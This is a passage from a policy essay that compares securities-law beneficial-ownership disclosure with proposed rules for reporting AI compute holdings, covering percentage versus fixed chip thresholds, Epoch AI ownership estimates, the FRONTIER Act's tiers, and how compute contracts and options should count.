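A US court considered the same technique that summer in *CSX Corp. v. Children's Investment Fund Management*. The Children's Investment Fund, a London hedge fund, wanted changes at the railway company CSX. It had swaps on more than a tenth of CSX's shares, spread over several banks so that no bank would have to report a stake. SEC staff advised the court that a standard cash-settled swap does not by itself make the investor a beneficial owner.

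Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled against the fund anyway. He relied on a part of Rule 13d-3 that covers arrangements made to evade reporting, and found that the fund had used swaps for that purpose, so he did not decide whether swaps always count. He also found that the fund had formed a group with another investor, 3G, months before they disclosed it. But he refused to stop them from voting their shares, and their candidates won seats on CSX's board. In 2011 the appeals court could not agree on the swaps and left open whether they counted. It also sent the finding about the group back for more detailed reasons.

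### The British and American answers

The United Kingdom settled the matter with a general rule. Since June 2009, investors have had to count contracts for difference together with their shares, whether or not they mean to seek control. Under the current rules of the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British markets, an investor in a UK company must report at 3% and at every further whole percentage point, within two trading days each time. If Continental had been a UK company under these rules, Schaeffler might have had to report 33 times on its way to 36%.

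Some derivatives follow the share price only in part, so the British rules adjust for this:

voting rights counted = shares the contract refers to × delta

Delta is how much the contract's value changes when the share price moves by one unit. A contract for difference has a delta of about 1, so it counts in full. A cash-settled option on one million shares with a delta of 0.4 counts as 400,000 shares. Because delta changes with the share price, an investor can cross a threshold without trading. Under the Companies Act 2006, British companies can also ask anyone they believe has an interest in their shares to disclose it, even below 3%.

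The United States was more cautious. In 2010 Congress added section 13(o), under which a swap on a company's shares makes the investor a beneficial owner only to the extent that SEC rules provide. In 2011 the SEC readopted its existing rules unchanged. In 2022 it proposed to treat holders of certain cash-settled derivatives as beneficial owners. That proposal excluded swaps on a single company's shares, which the SEC was addressing separately, so it would not have covered the Children's Investment Fund's contracts.

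In 2023 the SEC abandoned the new rule and issued guidance instead. The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel lists three cases in which a cash-settled derivative counts. The first is when the contract gives the investor power over how somebody votes or sells the underlying shares. The second is when the investor uses it as part of a plan to evade reporting, which was Kaplan's reasoning in the CSX case. The third is when the investor has a right to acquire the shares within 60 days, or at any time if the investor wants control. According to a law firm's article in the National Law Review, the guidance accurately states the law as it already stood, so it probably changed little.

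The SEC has tightened the 13D form, so an investor that has to file one must now list all its derivatives on the company's shares, including cash-settled ones bought from a bank. This requirement applies only once the investor has crossed 5% by other means. An investor with 4.9% in shares and ordinary swaps on a further 20% still has no duty to report in the US, while in the UK it would have had to report at 3%. The British rule is harder to evade because nobody has to prove what the investor intended. It also produces many more reports, some from traders with no interest in running the company.

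### How much investors buy before they report

Until 2024, an investor had ten calendar days after passing 5% to file a 13D and could keep buying in the meantime. The original bill had proposed seven days. Law professor Stanley Kaplan told the Senate in 1967 that seven days was too short to prepare and check the report. At the time, lawyers had to type it and deliver it to Washington. Investors now file electronically and can buy faster.

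The SEC proposed a filing deadline of five calendar days in 2022 but adopted one of five business days, effective February 2024. An investor that passes 5% on a Wednesday has until the following Wednesday to file, so in a week without holidays the change shortens the deadline from ten calendar days to seven.

The campaign for a shorter disclosure deadline began in 2011, when Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, a law firm known for defending companies against takeovers, petitioned the SEC for a deadline of one business day. Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues (2013), in *Pre-Disclosure Accumulations by Activist Investors*, examined about 2,000 filings by activist hedge funds from 1994 to 2007. They concluded that several of the petition's factual claims did not fit the evidence. They also found a surprising number of violations of the existing rules, which a shorter deadline would not address.

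More recent SEC figures also point to late reporting. In 2022, about 29% of initial 13D reports arrived within five business days. These made up about 41% of the reports that met the ten-day deadline, so only around 71% of initial reports were on time.

The SEC also estimated that in about 208 of roughly 215 activist campaigns a year, the investor had bought at least 90% of its reported stake within five business days of passing 5%. In the other seven, shares bought after that point accounted for an average of 9.1% of the investor's paper profit. In the one campaign a year where the investor had bought less than 75% by then, the figure was 22.6%.

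The SEC used these numbers to argue that the new deadline would not hurt activists much, and they support that claim. But they also imply that the deadline protects few sellers, since most of the buying is over before it arrives. The investors in the data had ten days to disclose, and some might have bought faster with less time. Five business days is still too long if the aim is to reveal a stake before it grows past 5%.

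Several commenters therefore urged the SEC to make investors pause their purchases until after they had disclosed their stake. Marc Steinberg, a law professor, wanted investors to report within one day of reaching 3% and to buy no more until a business day after the report. Wachtell Lipton suggested that investors who pass 5% should buy no more until two business days after they file. The SEC adopted neither proposal.

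### Does early disclosure deter useful activity?

Activists make much of their money from the rise in the share price after they report their stake. Zeng, in *Do Managers Exploit Private Information about Their Firm's Investor Base?*, puts this rise at about 6%. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and a campaign to improve it costs $4 million. A fund that has to reveal itself at 5% gains $3 million from a 6% rise, so it would lose money on the campaign. If it can build up to 8% first, it gains $4.8 million and goes ahead. Other shareholders then gain about $55 million without paying for the campaign. The people who sold the fund its last 3% miss out on $1.8 million, which is the amount the delay adds to the fund's gain.

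Critics of the shorter deadline worry most about campaigns that would no longer happen. Alan Schwartz of Yale and Steven Shavell of Harvard told the SEC that it was considering whether buyers should share what they know, but not whether they would still pay to find it out. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia expected the effect to be worst at small and medium-sized companies. The arithmetic supports this view, since a 5% stake in a $200 million company would earn only $600,000 from the same 6% rise, and a campaign there may not be much cheaper. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who dissented from the decision, made a similar point about fair payment for the work and risk involved, according to AIMA, a hedge fund trade body.

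Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time, justified the change on the grounds that the activist knows things the sellers don't. Critics replied that every successful investor knows something that others do not. Three accounting professors, Swanson, Young and Yust, also cited data showing that the price usually rises before the report, so people who sell during the delay still tend to benefit from the activist's buying. Company insiders may benefit too, with less justification. Zeng found unusually high insider purchases in the days before activists reported.

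Supporters doubted that activism was worth protecting. Labour unions cited a study linking hedge fund campaigns to cuts in jobs, research and investment. The law professors Robert Bishop and Frank Partnoy questioned some of the SEC's reasons for the change but recommended a deadline of five business days. They pointed out that employment at the target companies had been falling before the activists arrived. This is a serious problem for the study, because the cuts might have happened anyway. A group of senators noted that Australia, where holders of 5% must report within two business days, has had some of the most effective environmental and social campaigns. The hedge fund Elliott answered that activism is less common outside the US, though it is hard to separate the effect of disclosure rules from the effects of other differences in law and custom.

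The SEC accepted that a shorter deadline could discourage some campaigns but expected activists to adapt, partly because they may still profit after they report. Its evidence is adequate to support cutting the deadline by three days. It is much less useful for predicting the effects of a one-day deadline or a 3% threshold, which would force many more funds to disclose their stakes before they had finished buying.

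### A rule for shareholders, not for public safety

Section 13(d) protects shareholders. In *Rondeau v. Mosinee Paper Corp.* (1975), an investor had filed his Schedule 13D about three months late, and the company asked for a court order restricting his use of the shares. The Supreme Court refused because the late filing had done the company no irreparable harm. It said the purpose of the Williams Act was to ensure that shareholders facing a cash offer have adequate information.

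A disclosure rule for compute would have a different purpose from the securities rules. When a developer buys 100,000 chips, the seller doesn't need protection from a bad price, but members of the public who have no dealings with either company may be at risk. Neither company would have a natural reason to sue over a late report, so a regulator would have to enforce the rule.

The lighter form for passive holders is also harder to justify for chips. An index fund with 6% of a company's shares is less of a threat to its managers than an activist with the same stake, so it is reasonable for disclosure requirements to depend on the holder's intentions. But a company that uses its chips only to answer customers' questions today can start training a new model on many of them next month, so its present intentions reveal little about what it could do.

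Early disclosure would probably discourage fewer purchases of chips than of shares. An activist loses part of its profit when others learn of its plans. A developer that had to reveal a planned data centre early might pay more for land and electricity, and its rivals would learn how fast it was growing, but it would still earn money by selling AI services. The strength of the deterrent would depend on whether the reports were public, as 13D reports are, or confidential, as the Commerce Department's AI reports would have been.

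None of the compute laws and draft rules described earlier uses a percentage of a total, counts rights to buy, or treats companies that act together as one holder. Section 13(d) applies to chips only by analogy, and the most useful part of the analogy is probably the test of ownership. Under that test, the owner would be whoever can decide what the chips do, regardless of who owns the building.

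## How low should the threshold be, and should it be a percentage?

A rule that counts all the computing resources a company controls still needs a threshold. Lawmakers could set it as a number of chips, a share of the world's AI chips, or a sum of money. Each option would cover different companies, partly because most AI chips belong to companies that did not build the best-known models, and partly because the world's stock of these chips tripled in 2025.

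### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about five million of them and Meta about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly seven million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle combined.

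OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as the cloud company's, so it estimates use separately. The table gives its estimates of use for five developers in December 2025, from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's main estimate of the H100-equivalents running at the time.

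| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 3.8% |

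The five together used about 38% of the running chips. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, freely available models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on sites such as Instagram.

Some ranges are wider than others because the evidence behind them is weaker. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it rents, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and SpaceXAI's large sites in Memphis are well documented. Google and Meta do not disclose how they divide their chips between their AI labs and everything else, so the range for Google DeepMind runs from one million to two and a half million.

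The ownership estimates have error ranges too. Epoch AI runs its calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the middle 90% of the results. Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which owns more, because an error in total chip sales would shift both figures in the same direction. The estimates also leave out smuggled chips and manufacturers' unsold stock. Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some of the chips it assigns to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors. A regulator could not base a fine on these figures, but they show roughly whom a threshold would cover.

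### What 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% would cover

In the next table, the owners' thresholds are percentages of the 20 million chips sold, and the users' thresholds are percentages of the 16 million running.

| Threshold | Chips owned | Owners that would report | Chips used | Developers that would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200,000 | The five largest owners and SpaceXAI; probably some other cloud companies and Chinese companies | 160,000 | All five |
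| 2% | 400,000 | The five largest owners and SpaceXAI, and perhaps a few others | 320,000 | All five |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | Google, Meta, and probably at least two of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 800,000 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 10% | 2,000,000 | Google, Meta (narrowly), and at least one of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle | 1,600,000 | OpenAI |

The entries for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are partly inferred. The three companies have about 35% between them, so at least one must have 10% or more, and Amazon's Indiana campus alone had about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's user figures cover only five developers, so the internal labs of Amazon and Microsoft might also pass the lower thresholds.

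If the law counted only ownership, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would have to report at any of these levels. If it counted only use by AI labs, Oracle might never have to report, even though it supplies OpenAI. How the law treats rented capacity therefore matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic than whether the threshold is 1% or 10%.

A percentage threshold also limits how many companies would have to report, since at most 100 companies can each own 1% of the total. Five companies held 71% at the end of 2025, so at most 29 others could have owned 1% and at most 14 could have owned 2%, and the real numbers were surely lower. A 1% threshold would therefore put little strain on a regulator. It would also cover only very large companies, since 200,000 H100s would have cost over $6 billion at 2025 prices.

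The 5% and 3% thresholds of American and British securities law are a poor guide because they depend on how many shares can sway a vote, which has no equivalent for chips. Five percent of the world's AI chips was a million H100-equivalents. If one company could link them all, it could train a model with 10^26 operations in just over three days at the 35% utilisation assumed earlier.

### A total that nobody knows

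Unlike a company's share count, the total number of AI chips has to be estimated, and it depends on whether one counts chips sold or chips running. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million running chips assumes a one-quarter delay between sale and use. With a two-quarter delay, the estimate falls to about 12 million.

This uncertainty changes which developers would have to report at a 5% or 10% threshold. A 5% threshold would cover three of the five developers if the total is 20 million, with Meta Superintelligence Labs 4,000 chips short. It would cover four if the total is 16 million and all five if it is 12 million. A 10% threshold would cover none of them if the total is 20 million, only OpenAI if it is 16 million, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind if it is 12 million, with Anthropic 10,000 chips short. All five developers exceed the 1% and 2% thresholds with any of the three totals, even at the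 bottom of their error ranges.

The total also changes fast. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips and supplies them, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. One supplier added a tenth of the 2025 stock in three months.

A fixed number of chips soon becomes a tiny share of a stock that triples every year. The next table shows this for 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the cluster threshold in President Biden's order if one counts 16-bit operations. The figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that the stock keeps tripling. Epoch AI expects the stock to grow about as fast in 2026 as in 2025, though the investment figures it relies on would also fit a doubling.

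| End of year | World stock, H100-equivalents | 1% of the stock | 100,000 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 67,000 | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 20 million | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| 2026 (assumed) | 60 million | 600,000 | 0.17% |
| 2027 (assumed) | 180 million | 1.8 million | 0.06% |

A percentage threshold has the opposite weakness. A company that stayed at 300,000 H100-equivalents would have 4.5% of the stock at the end of 2024, 1.5% at the end of 2025 and 0.5% at the end of 2026. By then it would no longer report under a 1% rule, although it could still finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 11 days. Even a company that doubled its chips in 2025 lost a third of its share. A company could therefore fall below the threshold because of other companies' purchases, and might not know that it had.

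A company can also rise above a percentage threshold without buying anything. If officials revised their estimate of the total from 20 million chips to 16 million, a company with 180,000 chips would go from 0.9% to 1.1%. The same would happen more slowly if other owners scrapped old chips faster than they bought new ones, which is unlikely in the current market.

A developer's share of the world's compute matters if the worry is concentration. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two leading independent developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. A fixed threshold would cover both companies from the start but would not reveal their growing share unless somebody also published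 the world total.

### World total or national total

Lawmakers would have to decide whether the percentage is a share of the world's stock of chips or of one country's. In a country with 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the national stock is 5,000 chips, worth about $160 million, compared with 200,000 chips for 1% of the world stock.

A national total would suit a government that wants to know who controls the computing power on its territory. But it would first have to decide what makes a chip American or French. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies rent computing power outside China. Epoch AI groups owners by headquarters and does not estimate where the chips are. Its list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's stock. A government could collect locations from the owners, but only after deciding which owners must report.

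### Making a percentage workable

A workable percentage threshold would probably need an official figure for the total stock of computing resources. A regulator could announce each quarter how many H100-equivalents equal 1% of that stock, and companies would compare their holdings with that number. They would not have to estimate the total themselves, and nobody could accuse them of choosing a convenient one.

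The announced number would go out of date quickly. If the stock triples in a year, it grows by about 32% a quarter, so a number that equals 1% of the stock on the first day of a quarter equals about 0.76% on the last. A number announced yearly would fall from 1% to 0.33%. The regulator would also need sales figures from manufacturers. That is manageable, since Epoch AI's ownership data covers chips from only five (Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon). But Huawei is Chinese and would be unlikely to report to Washington, so an American figure would always include an estimate for China.

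Bands would make reporting more stable for companies near the threshold. A company could file a new report when it passed each of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and stop only after staying well below 1% for, say, two consecutive quarters. Meta Superintelligence Labs would then avoid starting and stopping its reports each time a revised estimate moved the threshold by a few thousand chips.

A fixed floor would help more. Suppose every company with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents had to report how many it holds, and officials calculated each company's share of the total. An error in the total would then distort the shares without hiding any company above the floor, because the percentage would decide only which companies face extra questions. This division of work makes sense because a company knows its own chips better than anyone, and only a regulator with everybody's reports can work out the total.

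### How low can a fixed threshold go?

One way to choose the threshold is to start from a training run that governments already want to know about. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days at 35% utilisation takes about 37,000 H100s. That was 0.19% of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would have cost a little over $1 billion. At most about 160 companies outside the five largest owners could have held that many, and probably far fewer did. With a 1% threshold, a company could have had enough chips to complete the run in 17 days without having to report them. If the purpose is early warning of large training runs, 1% is too high.

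*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold. Under this draft treaty, written by four people at MIRI, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI far more capable than people. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory, worth about $500,000. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are in machines linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would qualify.

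Clusters above this limit would be legal only inside monitored facilities. That goes well beyond disclosure, though the coalition would find existing chips partly through mandatory reports. The draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips so that nobody could complete a banned training run on unmonitored hardware in a reasonable time. This holds for a run of 10^24 operations, which would take 16 H100s almost six years at 35% utilisation. But they would reach 10^22 in three weeks, so the chip limit does little to enforce the lower training threshold. The limit also had to be high enough not to affect ordinary people, few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

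A disclosure rule with the same limit would cover universities, hospitals and many mid-sized companies. That limit makes sense for a ban, because a single undetected project could defeat it. But a government that only wants to know which companies are building up exceptional capacity would get an enormous number of reports, nearly all of them irrelevant. The EU's energy reports, which have a threshold equivalent to no more than about 700 H100s, suggest that a threshold in the hundreds is administratively possible. However, data centres file those reports once a year and do not have to track chips from one owner to another.

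### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Some critics would not use compute as a trigger at all. The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which quotes her, lists several ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can let a model use more compute for each answer, train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

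*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) examines the effect of using more compute per answer. A model trained with less than the threshold amount might match models above it if given enough compute at the time of use. The gains eventually level off, and a model like GPT-4 given 100,000 times its usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. The paper identifies serious problems with adding inference compute to the training total as a fix, because the result would depend on how each user runs the model. It tentatively suggests a second, lower training threshold alongside 10^26.

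This objection is much weaker against a holding threshold. A company that wants to use thousands of times more compute on every answer for many users needs the chips to do it, and those chips count toward a holding threshold. Distillation and fine-tuning are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at about 4 × 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s could do one percent of that, 4 × 10^22, in about 12 weeks. No threshold that exempts ordinary research groups would reveal such work.

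Other critics fear that thresholds will cover too much. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. It also expects the number of models added each year to keep growing, which could strain the agencies that enforce the rules. A fixed threshold for holdings of computing resources would likewise cover more holders as chips get cheaper.

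These criticisms imply opposite changes to the threshold, which should fall if small models become dangerous and rise if many harmless models exceed it. Defenders answer that compute thresholds are only a first filter. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that regulators can verify training compute after a run. Few other signs of danger can be both estimated in advance and checked afterwards. Heim thinks it is a mistake to treat compute thresholds and tests of a model's abilities as competing approaches, and wants research into combining compute with other measures, such as the number of users.

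The defence is fairly strong for disclosure. A company that reports its chips unnecessarily loses some staff time and perhaps some secrecy, while an unnecessary licence requirement may delay it by months. Lawmakers can therefore accept a cruder threshold for a report than for a prohibition. Hooker's point still limits what officials can conclude from the reports, since a developer with few chips may have a dangerous model.

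### Covering companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose a trigger based on the company itself. They argue that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large businesses that develop it, much as many American rules for banks and insurers depend on the size of the firm.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's case against training thresholds starts with OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. It beat earlier models at mathematics and coding largely because of new training methods and extra compute during use. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly stayed below 10^26 operations and still outperformed many leading models at these tasks. Ball and Ramakrishnan then ask how a legal definition of training compute would treat the compute that produces artificial training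 data, whether it would count repeated work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether all use would count as training if a model keeps learning while people use it. Different states could give different answers, and a company could arrange its accounting to stay just below the threshold.

They also point out that some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or fail to notice an employee who intends sabotage. Their sample clause would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Lawmakers could change the sum or count only spending on compute.

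A holding threshold already resolves much of this. It also applies to the company, and the questions about artificial data and failed runs do not arise, because a company's capacity is the same however it used its chips. The main choice for a disclosure rule is whether to measure the company in dollars or in chips.

A threshold in dollars has some advantages. Accountants already track spending, and the total includes rented computing power, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not avoid disclosure by renting all their chips. But the price of compute varies between companies and over time. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 390,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Epoch AI suspects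 that this price includes a large premium, and Anthropic may be paying up to three times as much per chip as OpenAI did. Rental prices also rose by about 30% in 2026, enough to raise a customer's annual bill from $800 million to more than $1 billion for the same chips.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company-based trigger to need fewer updates than a model-based one, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. They are probably right about which companies lead, but the argument is less convincing for the dollar amounts. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion in a little over nine days, although part of the money pays for answering users rather than for research.

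The main weakness of using a research budget to trigger compute disclosure is that it excludes inference. A cloud company with two million chips and a small research department would fall below the threshold, as would a company that ran other developers' models for a billion people. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their trigger to find the developers of the most advanced models, so missing these companies doesn't matter for their purpose, but it does matter for a government that wants to know where the chips are.

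### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, combines a training threshold with spending thresholds. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts). Companies in the higher of its three tiers would also have to meet the duties of the lower ones.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model before or at release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
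| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Publish a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

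The developer must add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own and repeat the test on the first day of every month. A developer that has begun a training run of the required size and spends $30 million a month on AI development will have spent $1.02 billion after 34 months. It then enters the second tier if its revenue is above $50 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would never cover it, because it spends only $360 million a year. A developer that spends $300 million a month would meet the second tier's spending test after four months and the third tier's after 34.

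The 36-month window makes the test steadier than a calendar-year one, since a company cannot avoid it by moving a large payment from December to January. But a company that suddenly starts to spend $1 billion a month would take ten months to meet the third tier's spending test.

A company that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations stays outside the Act however much it spends, which excludes cloud providers that only rent out their chips. Because of the revenue tests, a laboratory that spends $5 billion on development and sells nothing would remain in the lowest tier, even if it ran a very powerful model for its own purposes. The spending definition lists development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, so it appears to leave out the cost of serving customers.

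The bill's definition of an affiliate may be narrower than its sponsors intended. All three alternatives in the definition describe control "through an intermediary". Taken literally, that wording would exclude a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly but include one that it owns through another company. A court might read the definition more broadly, but an aggregation rule for chips would need clearer wording, because developers can easily place data centres in separate subsidiaries.

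The Commerce Department official in charge would have to review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years, and could raise but not lower them. Raising them would deal with cheaper chips and inflation. But if better algorithms made models below 10^26 operations dangerous, which is Hooker's concern, Congress would have to pass another law to respond.

To register, a large developer would have to give its names, addresses and contacts, but not the number of chips it controls. A privately held developer would also have to identify everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or owned that much in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would have to identify only holders of 50% or more. The bill thus borrows beneficial ownership from securities law and applies it to shares in the developer.

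Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at American cloud prices, if an operator that offers the system to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A fixed dollar threshold for training allows more operations each year, because the same money buys more computing. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, so $100 million would buy about 2.2 times as many operations after three years. At the rate cited earlier, better algorithms would also make each operation about 16 times as useful by then. A model just under the limit then could therefore be far more capable than one just under it today.

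Both bills date from July 23, 2026, and neither has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The original version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill targets. On November 19 Trahan released a revised summary under which stricter state laws would survive. The sponsors had not published the new bill text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the tiers in the next version could differ from these.

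## How should contracts, options and derivatives count toward a holding?

AI developers sign contracts for computing power years before the chips exist. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Anthropic has disclosed about $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure. Lawmakers have to decide when a right to computing power becomes a holding. Counting only working chips would leave these contracts out until the machines arrived, while counting every signed contract would include chips that nobody has made yet and some that the customer may never take.

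### Who can direct the chips, and who can take them back

If the law adapts the ownership test from securities law, the holder of a chip is whoever can decide what it computes. Control can pass from one party to another during a contract, so it also matters when that control begins and who can end it.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the chips do | From when | Who can take them back |
|---|---|---|---|
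| Firm purchase order | The buyer | Installation | Nobody, unless a lender has a claim |
| Capacity reserved for several years | The customer, within the provider's terms | The day the provider makes it available | The provider, after a default or any notice the contract allows |
| Take-or-pay contract | The customer, which pays even for idle capacity | As each part arrives | Usually only the provider, after a default |
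| Option to expand | The provider, until the customer uses the option | Delivery, after the customer uses the option | Nothing to take back before then |
| Right of first refusal | The owner | Only after the holder matches another offer | Nothing to take back before then |
| Joint venture or leased site | The tenant that installs the chips | Installation, after the lease starts | The landlord recovers the building, not the tenant's chips |
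| Chips pledged to a lender | The borrower | Already | The lender, after a default |
| Shares or warrants tied to chip purchases | Whoever buys the chips; the shares give no say | Delivery of the chips | Depends on the purchase contract |

A single contract often includes both a reserved-capacity term, which sets what the provider must keep available, and a take-or-pay term, which sets what the customer must pay. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 and make up any shortfall, according to Mint's *Explained*. The commitment is firm but set in dollars, so the number of chips it will pay for depends on prices over the next nine years.

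A signed contract can depend on something that hasn't happened yet. Lambda, a smaller cloud company, has agreed to supply Anthropic with about $41.3 billion of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that either side can end $34.9 billion of this if Lambda does not secure the lease on a building in time. Another supplier, Nscale, can bill Anthropic only for capacity that it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. The date of acceptance would be a good point for a disclosure rule to start counting capacity, because both companies have to agree on it and payment depends on it.

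An option to buy computing capacity is further from being a holding than a commitment to buy it. OpenAI has committed to buy 750 megawatts of inference capacity from the chip company Cerebras, arriving between 2026 and 2028, and has an option to buy another 1,250 megawatts for use by the end of 2030. Hudson Labs' *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*, a collection of passages from company filings, quotes these terms. Until OpenAI exercises the option, it has no control over the extra machines, and Cerebras has probably not built most of them.

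A right of first refusal is weaker still. From January to October 2025, Microsoft had one over OpenAI's new capacity, so it could offer to supply that capacity before OpenAI turned to another provider. This was a right to sell computing power, so it added nothing to either company's holding. A customer can have a similar right to a provider's spare capacity, but the customer gets chips only if it matches another customer's offer.

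Leased sites can cause confusion because the building and the chips often have separate contracts. In October 2025 Meta agreed with a partner to develop a data centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. Meta's leases there start in 2029, with an initial commitment of about $12.3 billion. They give Meta the right to use the property, so the site should add nothing to Meta's total until it installs chips there. Anthropic now leases some chips directly and houses them in buildings that others run for it, so a regulator that counted both contracts would count the same cluster twice.

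Many companies also pledge chips as security for loans. Under US securities law, a bank that lends against shares in its ordinary business does not become their beneficial owner until it has formally declared a default and decided to use its power over them. The same exception would suit chips, because the borrower keeps running them in the meantime.

Cloud companies offer customers OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on machines that the cloud companies control, and the developers earn money from this capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to move this capacity to research, and that including or excluding it changes the estimates by around 10 to 25%. These chips should count toward the cloud company's holding. Anthropic's prospectus describes the capacity that the developer controls itself as "a single, shared resource across all workloads",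 so there is little point in dividing it by purpose.

### Colossus 1, a contract that either side can end

Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use the site's entire capacity of more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX published a prospectus for its stock market listing. Willison (2026) reproduces the paragraph of the prospectus in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and a second site, Colossus II. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) adds up the fee over three years, but either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

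SpaceX had made a similar deal with Google, whose payments depended on SpaceX delivering 110,000 chips by September 30. Before then, Google could withdraw or take fewer chips. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, a post on the blog capefearadvisors, calculated that the two customers had firmly committed to at most about $9 billion of the $75 billion headline total.

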